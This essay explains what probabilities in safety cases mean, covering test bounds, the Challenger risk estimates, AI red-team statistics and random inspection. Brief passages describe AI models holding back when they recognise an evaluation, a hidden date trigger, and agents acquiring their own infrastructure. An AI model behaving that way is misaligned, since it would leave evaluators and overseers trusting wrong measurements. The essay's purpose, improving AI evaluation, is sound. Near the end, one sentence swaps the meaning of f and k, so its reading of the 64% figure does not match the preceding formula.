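# Unvalidated confidence and probabilities with known statistical properties in safety assurance

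## What a probability in a safety argument can mean

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The car industry and health care followed, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now provide for safety cases in their safety frameworks.

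The top claim in a safety argument might be that a chemical plant is acceptably safe to run. Hardly anyone can assert such a claim with certainty, so the people who write and judge safety cases attach probabilities to it and to the smaller claims beneath it. These probabilities look alike on paper, but they come from very different sources, and what anyone knows about their errors differs even more.

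### One alarm, three figures of 1%

Take an imaginary plant with an alarm that should sound whenever gas leaks. Its safety case contains the figure 1% in three places.

A probability in a safety argument can express an engineer's belief. For example, an engineer who has worked with similar alarms and read the drawings may believe that an alarm has a 1% chance of missing the next leak. Nobody knows how often such estimates are wrong unless someone has kept her earlier ones and compared them with what happened. Without that record, her 1% is a stated judgement. It may be an excellent one, but neither she nor the plant's owner can tell.

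Another 1% comes from the test team. The team released gas 299 times, and the alarm sounded every time. From this they inferred an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, because an alarm that missed 1% of releases would sound in all 299 trials only about one time in twenty. This is a measured rate, and the procedure's error rate is known: if the trials are independent, a team that always works this way will set its limit too low in at most 5% of cases. The statistics do not cover whether a staged release resembles a real leak. The step from the tests to the system in use is called the transport assumption, and it takes engineering judgement.

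The remaining 1% is a design probability, which the plant's owner set rather than estimated. The alarm records each hour's readings, and a random number generator selects each record for inspection with a probability of 1%. Over many draws, the inspected share will settle near 1%. A record that somebody wants to hide is as likely to be inspected as any other, because selection doesn't depend on a record's contents. The 1% probability may no longer hold if someone learns to predict the generator or keeps records out of the pool. It gives no information about how often the alarm misses leaks.

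The 1% can be read in two ways. As a frequency, it is the share of leaks that the alarm would miss over a long run. As a subjective probability, it is the strength of somebody's belief that the alarm will miss a given leak. Subjective probabilities obey the same arithmetic but need no long run, so a person can assign one to an event that will happen once or never.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish uncertainty in the world (aleatoric), such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world (epistemic), such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty about the alarm's miss rate. But even someone who knew the exact rate could not say which leak the alarm will miss, and more testing would not reduce that aleatoric uncertainty.

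### Two senses of "confidence"

Statisticians and safety assessors use the word "confidence" for different things. The test team's 95% is a confidence level, which describes how often the team's procedure, used repeatedly, yields an interval that contains the true value. For Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in a claim is an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. They call such assessments subjective judgements rather than objective measurements, although assessors can combine them with measurements.

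The two can differ greatly. Suppose that every alarm from one manufacturer misses 2% of leaks. About one in 420 of them will still pass 299 trials without a miss, and the test report, following the rules correctly, will give an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. That limit is wrong for every such alarm, and an assessor who knew the manufacturer's products would not believe it. The 95% is not the probability that this particular alarm misses fewer than 1% of leaks. To calculate that probability, one must also take into account what one believed before the tests.

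A claim may itself contain a probability, which adds to the confusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works with the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and explains the problem using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun. Past records show that 1 such prediction in 20 was wrong. If those records are a guide to the future, the forecaster can add that he is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process rather than the forecast itself. Barrett and colleagues report that they had difficulty finding the equivalent of that 95% for an AI safety case.

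These numbers do not divide neatly into subjective and objective ones, so that division is a poor guide to which to trust. The test team's figure involves judgement because it relies on the transport assumption, and the inspection figure does because it relies on the belief that the generator works and the pool is complete. The forecaster's prediction is entirely a judgement, yet it can be checked against a record.

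A more useful distinction is whether anyone has established how a number's errors behave. This can be done for a person's judgements by checking them against outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if, on comparable questions, the events to which he gave 10% happened about 10% of the time. The engineer at the plant could in principle build such a record too, if someone scored her estimates. But it takes a long time to build one from estimates of failures that almost never happen.

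### The Space Shuttle estimates

NASA had this problem with the Space Shuttle. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

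For the main engines alone he collected four estimates of failure:

- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer: 1 in 10,000
- engineers at NASA's Marshall centre: 1 in 300
- an independent engineer who consulted for NASA: 1 or 2 in 100

Feynman's own estimate was partly a count and partly a guess, and a reader can see which part is which. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, or roughly 500 missions' worth. There had been perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, which gives 1 in 500 per engine per mission before adding the known but unsolved faults. He estimated that the whole vehicle's chance of failure was "of the order of a percent".

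IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the figure of 1 in 100,000 to a safety analysis that NASA's Johnson centre published in 1985 because a shuttle was to carry a plutonium-powered spacecraft. The analysts gave each failure a probability level on worksheets. For a fracture in the casing or joints of a solid-fuel booster, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, they chose a level that a separate table translated as "remote" and as 1 in 100,000. The number covered only this kind of failure, and the vehicle as a whole could hardly be safer than that. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that he put the actual risk at 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He said that the figure came from engineering judgement in reviewing the design, since NASA did not feel that it had a statistical database.

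The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and believed that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the count covered unmanned rockets, whereas for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A committee overseeing an earlier study by the firm J. H. Wiggins had set similar data aside because they included motors 10 to 20 years old. It assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per booster instead, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Both disputes were about the transport assumption, in this case that old rockets predict new ones. Doubting that assumption is reasonable, but the doubt was not evidence for the rates the committee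 chose.

The shuttles have since retired. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) lists each vehicle's flights, 135 in all, and the two losses: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia, with another seven astronauts, in 2003. If the flights had been independent and the risk the same on each, arithmetic gives the following.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
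|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0135 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

Two losses in 135 flights are not consistent with management's figure of 1 in 100,000. They are consistent with the engineers' 1 in 100, but also with 1 in 30 or 1 in 300, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to about 5%. Before the Challenger accident, the record was even less informative. That flight was the 25th of the programme, and a risk of 1 in 100 would still have given a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so those flights were very weak evidence for 1 in 100,000.

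The assumption of a constant risk is also false. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model and 30 years of flights to estimate in retrospect how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had shown where the danger was. Orr (2015) cites the resulting estimates of 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by STS-133, one of the last. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. On these figures the working engineers were too optimistic as well, perhaps by a factor of eight. The 1 in 12 figure is not a measurement either, because the model behind it depends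 on many judgements and the analysts built it knowing about both accidents.

The same caution applies to a check that NASA's analysts made on the model. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, estimated a risk of 1 in 85 for the shuttle as it then flew and noted that this agreed with two losses in 129 flights. The figures do agree, but most of those flights used earlier and more dangerous configurations, and two losses would be consistent with a wide range of models.

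The record also did little to validate the engineers as estimators. Their estimate turned out tolerably accurate, but it was only one number for one vehicle. Testing whether their "1 in 100" generally meant 1 in 100 would have required estimates for many systems and outcomes for each.

### False precision and vague words

Writers on risk draw opposite lessons from the Challenger disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby say managers relied on unjustifiably precise numbers while engineers had serious qualitative worries about the booster seals. IEEE Spectrum blames NASA's resistance to numerical risk analysis. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the National Research Council urged NASA to use more such analysis. Both readings fit the facts, because NASA avoided the work of estimating probabilities but still quoted one.

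The standard example on the other side is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in April 1961. That February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had sent the Secretary of Defense an evaluation of the CIA's plan. They called the arrangements for supplies "marginal at best" and said ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They concluded that, despite the shortcomings, the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

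Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, describes how differently people understood the phrase "fair chance". David Gray, the officer who wrote it, meant it as a warning and later said that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, recalled reading it that way. But the commandant of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should have worked, supporters of the invasion quoted it in their briefings, and President Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on a "fair chance", their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, about twice what Gray had in mind. To reduce such ambiguity, Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a paper from inside the CIA, argued for using a few key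 expressions of odds consistently and unambiguously.

Sceptics reply that numbers give estimates a precision that nothing supports. Friedman gives a good example. In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said 60%, and teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40%. Nobody knew how to resolve the differences, and Obama said afterwards that the estimates had "disguised uncertainty". Some sceptics go further and hold that no estimate on such questions is reliable enough to use. Friedman answers that they would then have no grounds for calling any option more likely to succeed than another, and would have to give up most policy debate. His reply seems right against that extreme position, but it does not answer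 the milder view that a forecaster should be no more exact than the subject allows.

The two complaints are about different problems. If the chiefs had said "three in ten", Kennedy would have known what they believed and could have asked them why. He still would not have known how often events they gave a three in ten chance happened. Obama's advisers in 2011 gave clear percentages, but he had no indication of how far to trust each one. He would have needed their past estimates and the outcomes to judge that.

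## What a record of tests without failure shows

The 1% that the test team reported for the gas alarm follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the alarm misses each leak with probability p, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The alarm then sounds in a single trial with probability 1 − p, and in all of n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the team can rule out every p that would have made its own clean record a fluke. It picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and claims that the miss rate is below p if

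(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the team ran 299 trials. For a limit of 0.1% it is 2,994.2, so the team would need 2,995. Solving for p instead gives the zero-failure bound, 1 − α^(1/n), which is the lowest limit that n trials without failure support.

For most purposes, the 95% limit is approximately 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits the classic discussion of the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no adverse events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Under the rule, a limit ten times lower takes ten times as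 many trials.

If some trials fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the zero-failure bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives its equations. With x failures in n trials, the upper limit is the failure rate p at which the probability of x or fewer failures is α/2, and the lower limit is the p at which the probability of x or more is α/2. Because the method uses exact binomial probabilities, a 95% interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 299 clean trials, the upper limit is 1.2% instead of 1.0%, because half of the two-sided interval's 5% error probability is assigned to the lower limit. A report should therefore state which kind of limit it uses. One failure in 299 trials would raise the one-sided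 limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 trials with a single failure to get back to 1%.

Testers often see some kinds of failure and want an upper limit on the probability of each kind they haven't seen. If there are M possible kinds, Colombi and colleagues give a limit of ln(M/α)/n that holds for all the unseen kinds at once, where n is the number of trials and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 100 kinds and 299 trials, the limit is 2.5% at 95% confidence. Replacing M with the number of kinds still unseen gives a lower limit, but one that no longer holds with the stated confidence, because that number depends on the test results. Colombi and colleagues also prove that when the number of possible kinds is unknown, a useful limit can't depend on the number of trials alone. It must also use the pattern of what has appeared so far.

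### Targets that testing cannot reach

For a system that runs continuously, engineers state a failure rate per hour. At a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without failure is e^(−λT), so the rule of three becomes T = 3/λ. The best-known target in civil aviation is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Demonstrating at 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years of running one system.

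The target is sensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that each aircraft carries many critical systems. The rule they quote excluded software faults, although software was by then taking over the critical functions. However, the target is far too strict for anyone to check by testing.

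Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter case, a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems rarely have the budget for more than ten copies. Testing could in principle go faster for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second.

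Both papers then examine ways round the problem, one of which is to learn from debugging. As programmers find and repair faults, failures become rarer, and a reliability growth model extrapolates the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. The model predicted that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in real data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. Each repair may also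 introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure gives much assurance that it has not. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better models would not help, because the failure record contains too little information.

Redundancy is another way around the problem. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. With one input per second, that is roughly 10^-8 per hour, a figure obtained without measuring it directly. But it depends on the assumption of independence. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly failure probability could be anything up to about 1%. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found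 far more coincident failures than independence predicts. For better programs, a test that finds no coincident failures would not establish independence either. If coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and the testers may then estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

These arguments remain valid because they are mostly arithmetic, but they apply to extreme targets. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only on demand. If it is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, 2,995 simulated demands without a failure are enough, and a test rig can run that many. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case, and that developers who merely follow a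 standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Independence, inputs and the judge of failure

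Even at modest targets, the bound depends on its assumptions, including that the trials are independent. Suppose the alarm fails whenever its battery runs low, and the team ran all 299 trials in one afternoon on a fresh battery. The trials then shared the condition that mattered most, so together they provide hardly more evidence than one trial.

Tests of AI models are often not independent of one another. In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model prompts designed to elicit harmful output and count how often they succeed. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark authors generate many prompts from a few templates, so responses within a family resemble one another. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and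 a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The corrected sample size is a rough guide and should not be used in the Clopper-Pearson formula, because an exact treatment has to model the correlation.

The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are treated as independent trials, the 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users face.

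The bound also requires each kind of input to occur as often in the tests as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always relative to its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and fail constantly at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks with which to check.

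Someone must also recognise a failure when it happens. This is easy for the gas alarm, but Butler and Finelli observe that working out whether a flight control program's output was correct often takes longer than producing it. For an AI model, the judge is usually a person or another model, and the bound covers only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge catches half of them, 299 trials without a detected failure support a limit of 2% rather than 1%. Making this correction requires measuring how often the judge catches failures.

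### Stopping early and choosing tests along the way

The remaining assumption is that the team decided when to stop before it saw any results. Take an alarm that really does miss 1% of leaks. An honest run of 299 trials would pass it 5% of the time. Now let the team dismiss each miss as a bad trial and start the count again. Sooner or later it is certain to get 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. The report will then look just like an honest one, but the 5% error rate no longer applies. (If the engineers repair the alarm after a miss, a fresh count is proper, because they are testing a new alarm.)

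Peeking at results partway through does similar damage in other tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites the extreme case, in which someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every observation, and is free to stop at any time, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Yet auditors of AI systems have good reasons to work this way. Expert assessments of outputs are expensive, so auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases, choose each one based on the last, and stop when they think they have seen enough.

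Anytime-valid tests let an auditor check the evidence after every observation and stop whenever she likes. She starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis on each observation, at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, her expected wealth does not grow, however she picks her bets and whenever she stops. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. If she rejects the hypothesis when her wealth reaches 20, she has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process.

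For the gas alarm, the hypothesis is that the miss rate is 1% or more, and the team bets that it is really 0.1%. Each time the alarm sounds, the stake grows by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 0.9%. Each miss cuts it to a tenth. The stake reaches 20 after 332 clean trials, or after 587 trials if there has been one miss. If the team instead bets that the alarm is perfect, it needs only 299 clean trials, but the first miss reduces its stake to zero. The original test is equivalent to this second bet. The first bet needs 33 more clean trials, but the team can still reach 20 after a miss.

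Zhou and colleagues apply this to audits in which the auditor searches for a group of inputs on which a system performs badly. They test two hypotheses. The first is that the system meets a performance threshold on every group above a certain size, and rejecting it shows that the system has a weak spot. The second is that this auditor's search will converge on a weak spot within a set budget, and rejecting it shows only that the system has passed this auditor's examination. Together, the two tests can settle whether the system has a weak spot only if the auditor's search is sure to find any that exists, given enough time. Zhou and colleagues report that their method sometimes reaches a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, and they warn against claiming general robustness on the basis of a weak auditor's search. Anytime validity accounts for the stopping rule and the choice of cases,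 but not for failures that a judge overlooks or inputs that the auditor never tries.

### What clean AI evaluations establish

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the zero-failure bound puts its harm rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test 59.4% of the time. The two figures are consistent, since 0.1% is below 0.57%. It is a mistake to report a clean result as proof that the model never produces harmful output. At a rate of 0.1%, a million similar prompts would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

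Kaur's figures for larger tests show how slowly this improves.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean record in 520 prompts | In 2,100 prompts | In 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such suites can usefully show that a common kind of harm has become uncommon, but they show very little about rare and catastrophic harms. For example, a run of 520 prompts without a failure barely helps distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, and the mathematics is old. But developers could easily publish the numbers needed for the calculation,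 and they mostly don't. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

Testing with a skilled attacker is an alternative to running more prompts. If the attacker succeeds against dangerous models 90% of the time and against acceptable ones 10% of the time, a single failure is a lot of evidence that the model is acceptable. By Kaur's arithmetic, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match it at a harm rate of 0.1%. The attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate against dangerous models on a model known to have the dangerous capability, which developers seldom report doing. The rate against acceptable models is harder to find. If the model under test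 recognises the evaluation and holds back, the measured rates no longer apply to it.

### When failed attempts add up

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own infrastructure, require success at several stages. Complete successes are so rare that evaluators test the stages separately, starting the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and letting it try a few times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what a record of nothing but failures in these tests implies about a long campaign of attempts. They use an example from Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, an agent with this record could make 169 attempts before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.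 If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it could make only 10.

The difference arises because an agent that keeps its progress has more ways to succeed. Forty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at each milestone, since an agent with that rate would have a 1 in 40 chance of failing forty times in a row. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 16,600 from any given starting point. There are 166 possible starting points in 169 attempts, so the total chance stays just below 1%. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of that is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

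The test record is the same in both cases. Which case applies depends on the task and what the agent can save. An agent whose files survive a failed attempt is probably closer to the second case. Anyone who quotes the larger budget has to show that failures erase progress.

Both budgets also depend on the transport assumption, which here means that the agent's chance of success at a milestone, after any possible history in deployment, is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test. This must hold for every history, not just on average. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns every attempt succeeds, perhaps because of a leaked password, and that in the rest every attempt fails. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of 8.8%. The agent would pass both in 8.8% of campaigns, but multiplying the two rates would give only about 0.8%.

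More testing of the same kind cannot expose the error, because every trial starts from a prepared state. Two agents that behave identically from those states produce the same distribution of test records, even if one learns from its failures in deployment and the other does not. No statistical method can tell them apart from those records, and a thousand trials per milestone would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that their audit does not test the assumption, and mention a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone methods can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

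For the gas alarm too, evidence for the transport assumption has to come from outside the tests, for instance from records of real leaks or knowledge of how the sensor works. Such evidence can make the assumption more credible, but relying on records of past leaks means assuming that future leaks will be similar.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Some methods can estimate failure rates far too low for ordinary sampling to measure. The most established is importance sampling. Testers draw from an altered distribution in which the failure is common, then weight each result by how much more or less often it would occur in the original distribution. If the alteration makes a particular failure 100,000 times more frequent, each occurrence counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure.

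Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes experiments at the Alignment Research Center on very small language models, with one to four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, the researchers used the event that the model ranks one particular word fragment, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose fragments for which this had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model would need. To find the true probabilities, they separately ran the model about a billion times. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that used the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. The second method splits the activity in the final layer into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so that n runs yield n² artificial cases. This is valid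 if the two parts vary independently, the kind of assumption Butler and Finelli objected to in redundant software. Hilton's team could check its estimates only because the models were small enough to run a billion times.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, extend importance sampling to whole passages of text. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story off at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours difficult text. They recover the original probability by combining samples drawn with different strengths of this bias. The altered distribution must be able to produce everything that the original can, and the sampler must run long enough to explore it. If the sampler never finds one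 of the ways a failure can occur, the estimate will be too low, and the output may not show the error.

Another option is to extrapolate. According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated rare event probabilities for Claude models on a small set of test prompts and projected them to the much larger number expected in deployment. This avoids running an impossible number of trials but assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range, much as reliability growth models did for aircraft software.

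Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound, free of sampling error, on the probability that a language model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The model assigns a probability to every response it could give, and their method searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. However poor the search, the sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, provided that the judge classifies the responses correctly. A high sum therefore proves that there is a problem, but a low sum cannot show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed harmful responses.

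Each of these estimates applies to a particular prompt or distribution of inputs. Hilton cares about tiny probabilities mainly because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspapers with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies. He would randomise the details testers cannot get right, such as the name of the president, in the hope that a few combinations convince the model. An algorithm that examines the model's internals might then detect the trigger even if no sampled input sets it off. Hilton presents this as a research goal, and in his experiments the methods that ignored the internal structure still performed better. The approach also depends on someone thinking of a distribution that includes the dangerous case.

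## Detection probabilities set by random inspection

If the gas alarm's owner inspects a random sample of the alarm's actual records, she needs no transport assumption, because the sample comes from the records she wants to know about.

Suppose an operator has altered 20 of the year's records to hide faults, and the owner inspects each record with a probability of 5%. The operator may pick the dullest records, choose them all from a single week or study every earlier inspection first. If he cannot foresee or interfere with the draw, the owner's chance of drawing at least one altered record at this inspection rate depends only on how many there are, not on which ones he chose. An estimate of how often operators cheat, by contrast, can become wrong because an operator who learns of it can change his behaviour.

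### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Election officials in several American states check results by counting a random sample of paper ballots by hand. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, state officials rolled dice on a livestream after counties had uploaded lists of their batches of ballots. The rolls produced a random 20-digit number, the seed, which software used to select the batches. Anyone who knew the seed in advance could have worked out the selection and kept bad ballots out of those batches. Ten employees took turns rolling the dice for the 2026 audit, according to *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

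The machine counts also have to stay fixed once the audit begins, or someone could change them to match the hand counts. In June 2026 a Georgia official posted a hash, a short fingerprint of the machine-count file that changes if anyone alters the file. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains that anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the published file is the one the audit started with.

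### Design-based and model-based inference

Statisticians call this kind of reasoning design-based inference. The items are fixed, and the only randomness is in which ones the inspector draws. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) contrasts this with model-based inference, in which analysts treat the items themselves as random, for instance as draws from an imaginary infinite population.

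The design-based method goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) sets it out in three steps: describe the population, describe the design, and derive how a statistic behaves over all the samples the design could yield. If four records show 0, 0, 0 and 8 hours of downtime, their average is 2. An inspector who draws two records at random is equally likely to get any of six pairs. Three pairs average 0 and three average 4, so any single sample is wrong by 2 hours, but the average over all six pairs equals the true average. The sample average would be unbiased in this way for any four numbers, including numbers that somebody picked to mislead the inspector.

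Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, argues that estimating a population's average from a sample amounts to predicting the items outside the sample, so the prediction model should be central, not the selection probabilities. An inspector with a good model may learn more from a few records, but an inspected party who decides what the unseen records contain can make the model wrong. There is also a case for relying on selection probabilities when no one is manipulating the records. Hansen, Madow and Tepping concluded in 1983 that this approach, called design-based inference, is preferable for descriptive questions in reasonably large, well-designed surveys, though their conclusion does not cover small samples. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General"* (2011) explains that they preferred it because it avoids errors from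 a wrong model and loses little efficiency.

The selection probabilities must be known. In volunteer and web surveys, people decide for themselves whether to take part, so analysts have to estimate the probabilities. Heng, Shen and Guo (2026), in *Propensity Score Propagation*, warn that analysts who treat these estimates as known can get confidence intervals that contain the true value much less often than they should. An inspector who picks files by eye, or who cannot open a third of the files she draws, has the same problem, because the sampling design no longer determines each file's probability of being inspected.

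### The chance of drawing at least one bad item

If the owner selects each record independently with probability f, a given bad record escapes with probability 1 − f, and k bad records all escape with probability (1 − f)^k. Her chance of drawing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the records are bad (f = 5%) and an inspector opens 20 at random (k = 20), the probability that she finds at least one bad record is 64%. This assumes that she recognises every bad record she opens, and the probability is lower if she misses some.

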